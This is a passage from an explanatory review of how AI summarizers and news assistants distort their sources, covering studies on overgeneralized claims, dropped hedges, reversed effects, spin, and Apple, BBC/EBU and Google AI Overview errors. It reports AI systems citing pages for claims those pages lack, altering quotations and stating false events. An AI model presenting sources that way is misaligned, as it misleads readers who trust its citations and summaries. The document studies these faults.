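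But some of the changes remove information that a doctor would need. One abstract concluded that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, was better than placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, leaving out the doses, the duration and the comparison with placebo. Another abstract said that healthy factors "were associated" with a lower risk of later diabetes in women who had had gestational diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk. The scoring gives these changes the same weight as the one in the coffee sentence.

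Grawitch also objects that the study did not assess whether the broader claims were justified. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge this, and agree that science needs generalizations when the evidence supports them. Whether a trial justifies a claim about patients in general can depend on its size and how varied its patients are. *RIGOURATE* (2026) describes a way to score whether the strength and scope of claims in machine-learning papers fit the papers' methods and results. It assesses researchers' claims about their own work, but a similar check on summaries could separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

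The baseline is also open to dispute. Grawitch argues that abstracts are unusually cautious, that a digest for clinicians is a narrow comparison, and that people expect a summary to do some of the interpreting found in a paper's discussion section. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, gives a reason to doubt that abstracts are unusually cautious. He had GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly papers stated their main result in each section. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A medical summary that makes stronger claims than the abstract may therefore make stronger claims than the discussion too. The ratings may contain errors, however, because a language model made them.

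Peters and Chin-Yee reply that if a user asks only for a summary, any change in scope is a fault, because the original researchers may have avoided the broader claim for lack of evidence. This argument is convincing when a summary drops a dose, a population or a time limit, since readers can't tell that the original claim was narrower, but less so when only the tense changes, unless readers interpret the two tenses differently.

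### How people and models read generic claims

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how people understand such wording. The participants were 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. They read 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine, each in one of three versions: a bare generic, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", a past-tense version, or one hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". They rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were given the same task, with 50 runs for each model.

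Across all groups, past-tense claims scored 0.36 points lower than generics for how widely they applied, but 0.05 points higher for credibility. Hedged claims scored lower than generics on both. The effect of tense on perceived breadth depended on the reader. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, the difference between generic and past-tense claims was about 0.7 points for psychologists, 0.2 for laypeople and close to zero for the two models.

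The groups also disagreed about how broad the generics were. Compared with laypeople, psychologists rated their breadth 0.32 points lower and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower, while ChatGPT-5 rated it 0.25 points higher and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. A general reader may therefore take a generic sentence more broadly than the researcher who wrote it intended.

Laypeople also read past-tense claims more broadly than the specialists did. Peters and colleagues conclude that past-tense wording may not reliably stop the public from overgeneralizing, which weakens the earlier advice to developers. A summary for general readers may need to state explicitly who took part and how long the study lasted.

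At the end of the survey, participants chose the best way to report a statistically significant finding of medium size. Of the people who answered, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", 16% preferred the past tense, and 6% preferred the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its runs, often because it was direct and easy to understand, while DeepSeek chose it in 4%. The wording most people preferred has the same form as LLaMA's sentence about enoxaparin, which the 2025 study gives as an example of overgeneralization. That study's counts of overgeneralizations therefore include some sentences in a form that most of these participants considered suitably cautious.

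The survey presented sentences without the surrounding paper, and its participants came from Western countries. The ratings also don't separate what a sentence claims from whether the reader believes it. How the models rate generic sentences may differ from how they write when they summarize.

### Do newer models still overgeneralize?

No published study appears to have repeated the 2025 test on models from late 2025 or 2026. In the nearest attempt, Grawitch informally used the three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize Peters and Chin-Yee's paper. The summaries did not reliably contain the same kinds of generalization. Grawitch calls this anecdotal, and a test on one paper, especially one about overgeneralization, can't show how the models summarize clinical trials.

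Other recent studies measured related problems:

- Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize the records of 200 clinical trials for clinicians, patients and insurers. One annotator scored 51 pairs of texts from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average was only 1.55 for avoiding claims that went beyond the trial data, the lowest of six scores. The scoring did not separate widened claims from other additions.
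- *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 frequently overstated the strength of evidence. Asked whether an operation on the shoulder blade improves arm function in muscular dystrophy, it noted that there were no randomized trials but still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". This was question answering, not summarizing.
- *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared expert summaries of a consensus on knee rehabilitation with summaries by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0. A consensus statement already gives general advice, so it is a poor test of whether models widen the results of a single study.

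## How do findings get reversed and qualifiers dropped?

A summary can overgeneralize a finding but still get the effect right, while other changes make an uncertain effect look certain or name the wrong treatment as the better one. In an invented trial, 915 people over 75 with heart failure took drug A and another 915 took drug B. Within 12 months, 156 people on drug A and 183 on drug B were admitted to hospital. The paper concludes: "In people over 75 with heart failure, drug A may lower the risk of hospital admission within 12 months compared with drug B, but we found no clear difference (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.03)."

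The relative risk is the share of patients on drug A who needed admission divided by the share on drug B:

$$\frac{156/915}{183/915} \approx 0.85.$$

The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If 20 in every 100 patients on drug B go to hospital, the interval for drug A is 14 to about 21. Drug A might prevent up to six admissions per 100 patients, or it might add about one.

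Each row of the table keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Change | Sentence in the summary | What a reader would believe |
|---|---|---|
| Population lost | Drug A may lower the risk of hospital admission within 12 months compared with drug B, but there was no clear difference (0.85, 0.70 to 1.03). | The result applies to patients of any age. |
| Time frame lost | Drug A may lower the risk of hospital admission compared with drug B, but there was no clear difference (0.85, 0.70 to 1.03). | Any benefit lasts as long as the treatment. |
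| "May" lost | Drug A lowers the risk of hospital admission compared with drug B, but there was no clear difference (0.85, 0.70 to 1.03). | The benefit is real, and the trial was too small to confirm it. |
| No clear difference becomes a benefit | Drug A lowers the risk of hospital admission by 15% compared with drug B. | The trial proved a benefit and measured its size. |
| Groups swapped | Drug B lowers the risk of hospital admission by 15% compared with drug A. | Drug B is the better choice. |

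A summary can make the last error even when it copies the number correctly. If the relative risk for drug A compared with drug B is 0.85, the relative risk for B compared with A is 1/0.85, or about 1.18. A summary that names drug B first but keeps the 0.85 therefore reverses the finding.

A summary can also err in the other direction by saying that the drugs work equally well. The trial doesn't show that either, because the interval includes a 30% reduction in risk.

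### Errors in the direction of an effect

Changing a single word can reverse a finding. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) gives the example of a trial in which vitamin A increased iron levels in the blood. Replacing "increases" with "decreases" makes the claim false but would barely lower a score based on shared words.

Early systems often got the direction of an effect wrong. *MS2* (2021) tested machine summaries that each covered several medical studies, and only 67 of 133 gave the same direction of effect as the reference summary. The other 66 were not all reversals, because summaries could also be labelled "no change" or "insufficient evidence".

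Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, studied the first widely used chatbots. They had GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT summarize 53 Cochrane reviews from their abstracts, without the reviewers' conclusions. Six medical experts, one for each field, then described the errors, which the researchers sorted into types:

- A contradiction misreports the finding itself. One summary said that certain antipsychotics were effective against psychosis in dementia, but the review had found a negligible effect.
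- A "certainty illusion" makes the evidence sound stronger or weaker than it is. One review had moderate-certainty evidence that a procedure on narrowed brain arteries raised the short-term risk of stroke and death, and the summary conveyed low confidence in that finding.
- A fabricated error adds a claim with no basis in the source, such as a better quality of life from neck exercises when the review did not mention that outcome.
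- An attribute error adds, drops or changes a detail. One summary left out which type of dementia a review covered.

The second example shows why extra caution isn't always safe. A patient who reads that the evidence of harm is weak may agree to the procedure.

The experts linked potential harm mainly to misinterpretations and missing information. They found no harmful attribute errors, though the sample was small and each field had only one expert. ChatGPT made factual errors in fewer than 10% of summaries when it received only the review's objectives and main results, and in a larger share when it received the whole abstract.

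In *RWESummary*, Mukerji, Jackson and colleagues (2025) tested for errors in the direction of an effect separately from other errors. They work for Atropos Health, a company that answers clinicians' questions by analyzing patient records. Nine models received the results of 13 such analyses as structured data and wrote a summary of each. Three language models then judged whether the summaries gave the right direction for each effect (positive, negative or neutral), copied the numbers correctly and covered all the important outcomes, with 1 as a perfect score.

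| Measure | Lowest score | Highest score | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of effect | 0.72 | 0.95 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Accurate numbers | 0.77 | 0.97 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 1.0 | Gemini 2.5, o3 and o4-mini |

The other models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The three Gemini models did better than the three from OpenAI and the three from Anthropic on a combined score that gave the most weight to direction.

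That ranking is weak evidence. The scores are consistent with 39 yes-or-no verdicts per model, three for each summary. If so, the best and worst models differed by nine verdicts on direction, the equivalent of three summaries. All three judges were among the models tested, and no human checked their verdicts. A score of 0.72 doesn't mean that 28% of the summaries reversed a finding, because calling a neutral result positive also counts as an error.

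A summary can get the direction right and still hide how uncertain a result is. In an example from the paper, an analysis compared two kinds of diabetes drug in people with lung disease. The odds ratio for hospital visits due to flare-ups of one condition was 0.40, with an interval of 0.155 to 1.03. The model correctly reported no statistically significant difference and gave the p-value, 0.058, but left out the ratio and the interval, so a reader can't tell that the data fit anything from a very large benefit to a slight harm.

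Newer models can still favor the direction they expect. In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) gave models a puzzle about 12 invented laboratories, some of which had recorded every increase as a decrease and every decrease as an increase. The models had to identify those laboratories. The best answer satisfied 23 of 24 constraints, while another satisfied 22 but agreed better with expected biology. Claude Opus 5 found the best answer in 13 of 48 cases, and in 38 when the researchers removed the biological preference. GPT-5.6 Sol improved only from 31 to 37, which could be chance. A scientist might also prefer the more plausible answer when the evidence is this close. In a summary, though, the same preference would lead a model to reverse a surprising result it was supposed to report.

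### From "may" to "is"

The best evidence on dropped qualifiers comes from Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. In one example, a radiology report lists chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on a chest X-ray. A small Qwen model, asked only to paraphrase the sentence, dropped the qualifier and attributed the feature to the disease.

The researchers had five models rewrite 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether one version expressed more certainty than the other, without knowing which was the original. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that expressed either more or less certainty than the original.

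| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as a news report | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty more often than it lowered it only in radiology, where Llama did the opposite.

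Models might raise certainty more often than they lower it simply because a hedged sentence has more room to become certain than to become vaguer. To check, Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of hedged and confident sentences. On the scientific findings, four of the five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the hedged sentences and lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the confident ones. The limited room at each end of the scale therefore doesn't explain the whole tendency.

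These rates include slight differences, which people often disagree about. Agreement among the human annotators was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the judge matched the annotators' average opinion better than a typical annotator did. It also found changed certainty in only 23.9% of news sentences that people had written about the same findings, so it doesn't flag almost every sentence. The comparison with human writers is rough, though, because they may have had more context than the models.

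Larger models were not reliably better. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of cases, an improvement on Haiku, but the full GPT-5.4 changed it in 46.1%, about the same as nano. Repeated rewriting made some results worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A long document summarized in stages goes through similar rounds of rewriting.

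In a further test, the models paraphrased, simplified or summarized 500 whole abstracts rather than single sentences, and 15% to 25% of the claims changed in certainty. Increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In full radiology reports, 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty. The researchers call these results initial evidence because they have not fully validated their method for matching claims across whole documents.

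The effect of temperature is unsettled. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalized conclusions at temperature 0, but Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty at that setting, mostly increases. The studies used different models and measured different things, so both results may be correct.

Conversational hedges such as "I guess" may be easier to lose than formal ones such as "may". *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined shortened transcripts of Japanese medical videos and found that compression mainly removed conversational hedges, while formal ones were better preserved.

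### When the abstract oversells the trial

A model can also pass on exaggeration from the source. Medical researchers use the term "spin" for wording that makes a weak result sound positive. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that found spin in about 60% of abstracts of trials whose main result was not statistically significant.

One such abstract compares two treatments for advanced breast cancer. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the disease progressed in the two groups, was 0.92 (interval 0.74 to 1.14). The original conclusion calls treatment A "at least as effective" as the other treatment and says the results slightly favor it. A version rewritten without spin says treatment A "was not more effective".

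Yun and colleagues used 30 pairs of cancer abstracts like this one. They asked 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised the rating by 3.38 points on average. In an earlier study with the same abstracts, spin raised human experts' ratings by 0.71 points.

Each model then simplified both versions for a fifth-grader, and three models rated the simplified texts. Those based on abstracts with spin scored 2.47, 3.59 or 4.32 points higher, depending on the rating model. These differences were close to those for the original abstracts, so the models passed the spin on but did not clearly amplify it. With 150 abstracts from other fields, the differences were smaller, at 0.80 to 1.70 points. However, GPT-4o had written the versions without spin and may have left some in.

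The paired abstracts also differ in content as well as tone. The rewritten breast cancer abstract adds death rates and omits a secondary measure that leaned toward treatment A, so some of the change in ratings is a reasonable response to different evidence. However, the human experts read the same pairs, so this does not explain why the models reacted more strongly. No human readers rated the simplified texts.

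Whether passing on spin is unfaithful depends on what the summary presents as fact. "The authors conclude that treatment A is at least as effective" is faithful because it accurately reports their claim. "Treatment A works slightly better" is harder to defend because it follows the conclusion and states as fact something the abstract's main result doesn't establish. Silently replacing the conclusion would also be wrong, because the reader would not learn what the authors claimed.

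A better summary would report both: "The trial found no clear difference in how long the cancer took to progress. The authors still consider treatment A a further option." Even the version without spin slightly overstates the result if readers take "not more effective" as proof of no benefit, because the interval includes a 26% reduction.

Models can often recognize spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly, though the average across models was 67%. When models were instructed to check for spin before rating the treatment, the difference in ratings fell from 3.38 points to 1.14.

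Abstracts can overstate a result without obvious spin. When Thelwall compared the sections of papers, the discussion had the weakest claims in six of eight journals, including the healthcare journal. A summary based only on the abstract could therefore be faithful to it and still sound more certain than the full article. But the study did not test summaries, and the model that rated the claims was given the full article, so the results do not show how it would rate an abstract alone.

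Machine learning abstracts have become less hedged since the release of ChatGPT. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) counted words such as "may" and "suggest" in abstracts from four conferences. The rate fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, or from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. The rate of assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed the same.

Jang and colleagues consider this consistent with chatbots removing caution from authors' drafts, but they did not identify which authors had used one. Thelwall cites a study that found hedging had already declined in *Science* between 1997 and 2021. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, found that after 2022 the trend in hedging shifted downward for preprints in artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology, but upward for medical preprints. These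 studies concern how researchers present their own work, so they are only indirect evidence about how models summarize someone else's.

### When the question leans one way

The way a reader phrases a question can influence the direction of the effect a model reports. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, had eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer patients' questions from abstracts of clinical trials. Each question had a positive and a negative form, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", and the model received the same abstracts for both. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified the effect described in each answer as higher, lower, the same or uncertain.

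Two answers to the same positive question agreed on the direction 76.2% of the time. Agreement fell to 72.0% when one question was positive and the other negative. Changing the wording had an effect, but most of the disagreement occurred without it.

That baseline is worrying in itself, because when two answers based on the same abstracts give different directions, at least one must be wrong. If 23.8% of pairs disagree, at least 11.9% of the answers are wrong, assuming the judge classified them correctly. Many of these errors may be confusions between "the same" and "uncertain" rather than full reversals.

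The effect was larger in conversations where the user persisted. The simulated patient first asked how effective or ineffective a treatment was, then mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, and finally thanked the model for its advice, whether or not the model had given any. Agreement was 78.4% between two positive conversations and 70.7% between a positive and a negative one. Whether the wording was plain or technical made no measurable difference.

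Some of the paired questions are not true opposites. Some studies can show that a treatment helps a condition while others show that it is harmful, so a model could answer "yes" to both questions. But the largest effect came from the pair "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?", which ask for the same information.

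## What errors reach people through news assistants and other products?

A news assistant usually has to find a document before it can answer, whereas benchmarks such as Vectara's and FACTS Grounding give the model one. The assistant's answer can be wrong because it distorted a good article or relied on an outdated one. The assistant can also cite a page for a claim that the page doesn't contain.

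*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports that three assistants told journalists in late May 2025 that Francis was still pope, although he had died in April. ChatGPT supported its answer partly with Wikipedia's article about the Finnish broadcaster Yle, which doesn't contain the claim. Gemini gave no source. Only Copilot clearly had the right information and misused it, since its answer cited Wikipedia's article on Francis and gave the date of his death.

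### The BBC's first study

In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news for *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants* (2025). It lifted its usual block on AI assistants accessing its website and prompted them to use BBC News sources where possible. Then 45 journalists reviewed 362 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one, and found significant issues of some kind in 51%.

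The foreword says that 19% of the answers citing the BBC introduced factual errors, and that 13% of quotations from BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article cited. Both figures may be too high. The first comes from 45 errors in about 240 answers, so if some answers had several errors, fewer than 19% of answers were affected. The second comes from eight faulty quotations in 62 answers that quoted the BBC. An answer can contain several quotations, so the share of faulty quotations may be well below 13%.

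Some of the errors distorted the source. Copilot wrote that Gisèle Pelicot, a French rape survivor, uncovered the crimes against her because of her blackouts and memory loss. According to the cited article, she learned of them when police showed her videos they had found. Perplexity changed "funny" to "loving" in a statement by the family of the singer Liam Payne. It also attributed a lawyer's criticism of the Welsh government's pandemic response to the official inquiry's report.

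In other cases, the assistant used a bad source or credited the wrong one. When asked for the latest on Scottish independence, Copilot relied on a BBC page from 2022 and wrote that Nicola Sturgeon had "recently" launched a campaign. The summary was otherwise accurate, but Sturgeon was no longer in office. In an answer about shoplifting, Copilot cited a BBC article for details that apparently came from a police website.

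The journalists also rated how well each answer represented the BBC content it used. They found significant problems in 15% of ChatGPT's answers, 17% of Perplexity's, 27% of Copilot's and 34% of Gemini's. These figures come closest to a rate of unfaithful answers, though they also reflect missing context and sourcing problems.

### The 45% figure

The second study involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of the same four assistants a shared set of 30 questions, and some added their own. Journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers. Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue, 31% had a serious sourcing problem and 20% had a major accuracy problem.

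The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), describes this as misrepresenting the news "45% of the time". The 45% is the share of answers with a significant issue on at least one of five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, separating opinion from fact, editorializing and context. It is therefore not a rate of unfaithful summaries. An answer that reports an article correctly but gives no link can count toward it, and so can one that faithfully repeats an outdated article. The next table shows how different the failures were.

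| What the assistant wrote | What was wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items" (Gemini) | The cited White House page presents the tariffs as punishment for not acting on fentanyl trafficking | Distortion |
| According to a Georgian broadcaster, Elon Musk did not give a Nazi salute (Perplexity) | Perplexity had found no coverage of the subject on the broadcaster's site and took that as a denial | Distortion |
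| A bird flu vaccine trial is under way in Oxford (Copilot) | The cited article is from 2006 | Outdated source |
| CBC News "emphasizes" the role of climate change in the Los Angeles fires (Gemini) | None of the five sources was from CBC | Wrong credit |
| Detailed figures on China's exports (ChatGPT) | Many of them are in neither cited source | Invention or missing credit |

Gemini's sourcing also raised the overall share of answers with a significant issue, which falls from 45% to about 34% when Gemini is excluded. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. In 42% of its answers, it gave no link to any specific article. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's sources. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have responded to this by naming the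 broadcaster without linking to it.

Even the 20% figure for accuracy includes outdated articles as well as distorted ones. The narrowest measure covers only direct quotations. Of the 1,053 answers that contained one, 12% had significant problems with the quotation's accuracy, from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. For example, Perplexity changed the European Parliament's statement that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation" to say that they "remain unmet".

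The BBC's own results improved between the two studies. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, a drop too large to be chance alone, though the questions and product versions had changed. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance.

No 2026 round of the study seems to have appeared, although the EBU had said it was looking for ways to continue the research. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cited the 2025 figures, which describe assistants running on older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The article also reports that 10% of people in an international survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

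### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's notification summaries are a clearer case of distortion because the software doesn't have to find sources and only shortens alerts already on the user's phone. In December 2024, a summary of BBC News alerts said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. This was false, and the BBC had not reported it. The BBC complained to Apple, and Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, called on the company to remove the feature.

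Other summaries made an event sound further along than it was. When the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for the arrest of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, a summary of a *New York Times* alert read "Netanyahu arrested". Another said that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship when he had only reached the final. An early news summarizer reported Zac Goldsmith's win in a primary as his election as mayor.

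Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly. In January 2025 it suspended them for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining summaries in italics. Later that year it brought news summaries back as an option, with a warning that they could change a headline's meaning. The complaints show that serious errors reached users, but not what share of summaries were wrong.

### Google's AI Overviews

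AI Overviews are generated answers that Google shows above its search results, with links to supporting pages. In *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, Petrova (November 2026) reported that one claim in nine lacked support in its cited sources. The figure comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, for which Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews.

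Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, split the overviews into single claims and compared each one with the text of all the cited pages, producing verdicts on 98,020 claims.

| Verdict | Share of claims (%) | Example of a claim | What the cited pages said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6 | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | The same |
| Loosely supported | 4.4 | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | That end time, but for the 2025 ceremony |
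| Sources conflict | 1.4 | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | 2023 on one page, 2024 on another |
| Contradicted | 2.7 | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon | It loops around the Moon without entering orbit |
| Not mentioned | 7.0 | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | Other ticket sellers |

The last three rows add up to the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. They call the claims in the last row "omitted", but these are additions to the sources, not omissions from a summary. A strict judge would probably also count the claim about the end of the Oscars as unsupported.

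Two annotators checked 100 verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with the model on 98. The other two verdicts were errors in Google's favor. The model therefore seems reliable on the text it had, but the researchers did not collect pages from social media and video sites. Of the claims classed as contradicted or not mentioned, 5,658 were in overviews that cited such pages. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%.

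Even that minimum may be too high, because some pages changed between Google's answer and the researchers' visit, which made correct weather forecasts look unsupported. Only 48% of claims in the climate category, which consisted largely of weather searches, passed the check, compared with 95% in health.

The 2.7% of claims that a cited page contradicted are the most likely to be distortions, though some of them conflict with the page only because it changed. A claim that no cited page mentions might be invented, or it might be correct information from another source. Google's system also draws on the Knowledge Graph, the company's database of facts, so it may have taken some of these claims from there without citing it.

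Although 11% of claims failed the check, 58% of the overviews contained at least one that did. With about 13 claims per overview, that figure would have been 78% if the errors were independent, so the unsupported claims were concentrated in some of the overviews.

In June 2026, Bonk (2026) reported that a German court had held Google liable for false answers in its AI Overviews.

### What a wrong summary does to its reader

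Sim, Eiger and Kohno (*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, 2026) tested whether a wrong summary changes people's memory of something they saw themselves. They first asked two consumer AI systems for factual, neutral summaries of two nearly identical animated clips in which a car hits a pedestrian. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision.

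That omission is striking, but it does not give a general error rate, because the source was video rather than text and the 20 summaries covered almost the same 25-second scene. On a more varied set of 120 clips, *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) found that 64% of summaries included every legally relevant event and 55% had no factual errors.

A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶* (2026), describes the memory experiment. The 331 participants watched a clip, then read either an accurate or a misleading AI-generated summary of it one or two days later. Those who read an accurate summary remembered key details correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who read a misleading one. Telling participants that AI had written the summary made no difference.

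The researchers chose the misleading text, so the gap shows how much such a summary can distort memory, not how much a typical one does. The accurate summaries may also have widened the gap by refreshing people's memories. The memory test measured the effect of misleading information, so it doesn't show what happens when a summary leaves out the main event.

The result matters for products that rely on people to catch mistakes, such as AI scribes. A doctor who checks a scribe's draft usually has only their own memory of the visit to compare it with. If reading the draft changes that memory, the doctor may approve an error they would otherwise have noticed. The experiment did not test this, and a doctor who took part in a conversation may remember it better than someone who watched a short clip.

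Summaries can also affect decisions. In an experiment reported in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, people said they would buy a product 84% of the time after reading positive AI summaries of its reviews, but 52% of the time after reading the original reviews. The researchers attribute the effect partly to subtle changes in framing.

News organizations may lose trust because of errors that AI assistants make. In a survey of 2,000 UK adults, the BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* found that many people assume AI news summaries are accurate and, when a summary is wrong, blame the news provider as well as the AI developer. The EBU and BBC report that 42% of adults would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

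## Why do models depart from a source they can read?

Copilot told journalists that Francis was still pope, but the same answer gave the date of his death, so missing evidence can't explain the error. Researchers have suggested that knowledge from training can outweigh the text, that rewording the text changes its meaning, that training on people's preferences rewards answers that sound complete, and that reasoning before answering adds inferences. As discussed earlier, early summarizers also learned to add details because they were trained on reference summaries containing facts missing from the articles, and a passage's position in a long input can affect how faithfully a model uses it.

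### Learned expectations

Suppose a newsletter announces that a village will celebrate Christmas on December 12 because its hall closes for repairs the next day. A model has begun its summary with "The village will celebrate Christmas on December", and the next token will be "12" or "25". In its training text, "25" nearly always followed such words. The newsletter has to shift the odds far enough to overcome that:

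$$\frac{p(12 \mid \text{newsletter})}{p(25 \mid \text{newsletter})} = k \cdot \frac{p(12)}{p(25)}$$

Here $k$ is the factor by which the newsletter multiplies the odds of "12", the correct date. If "25" starts out 1,000 times as likely as "12" and $k$ is 20,000, the odds end at 20 to 1 for "12", and the model would still write "25" about 5% of the time. For a committee meeting, where neither date is more common, the same $k$ would leave a risk of about 1 in 20,000. If $k$ were below 1,000, the wrong date would still be more likely. In *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a model that favors "Tokyo" although the text in its prompt is about "Paris 2024".

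If this explanation is right, errors should tend toward familiar content and be more common when a document contradicts something the model learned well. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested the second prediction on GPT-5.2 and five small open models. They asked each model questions in several wordings and kept those it answered consistently. Then they supplied a passage that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. If a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder from an asteroid, a plausible contradiction attributed them to Mars's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party.

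Contradictions made little difference when the models had to copy out the sentence containing the answer. But all of them did worse at answering multiple-choice questions using only the passage when it contradicted what they had learned. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, scoring about 31 percentage points lower on absurd passages than on passages that agreed with what it had learned. The researchers chose questions on which each model had a firm answer, so this drop is not an error rate for ordinary documents.

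Documents can also override what a model has learned. Sun and colleagues reversed the instruction and told the models to ignore the passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with what it had learned, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. The model had trouble keeping the passage and its memory separate, whichever one it was told to use.

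This helps reconcile earlier studies that Sun and colleagues review. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models tended to stick to what they had learned, while Xie and colleagues (2023) found that models often followed a contradicting text if it was convincing. Kortukov and colleagues (2024) found that models changed their answers to match real documents more reliably than artificial tests had suggested, but less reliably when the learned answer also appeared in the text. A model would therefore be more likely to misreport the newsletter if the newsletter also mentioned December 25.

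How well a model knows the subject seems to matter too. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that the number of views of a subject's Wikipedia page predicted whether models followed or resisted a text that contradicted their training. By contrast, when Ha and colleagues reversed the claims in medical abstracts, all the models followed the false versions. A model is less likely to have a firm expectation about the result of one meta-analysis than about a famous person.

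Learned expectations can't explain errors in which the wrong version is no more familiar than the right one. An AI scribe recorded a thumb splint after the clinician had changed the plan to a wrist brace, though general knowledge doesn't make a thumb splint the more likely treatment. The same goes for the early summary that confined Buhari's fight against corruption to the northeast of Nigeria.

### Rewording and compression

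A model that copies a sentence keeps its names, numbers and conditions together. To reword or shorten the sentence, the model has to choose which of these details to keep and how to reconnect them. Summaries that copy less should therefore contain more errors, and many of those errors should be details from the source that are combined wrongly or missing their conditions.

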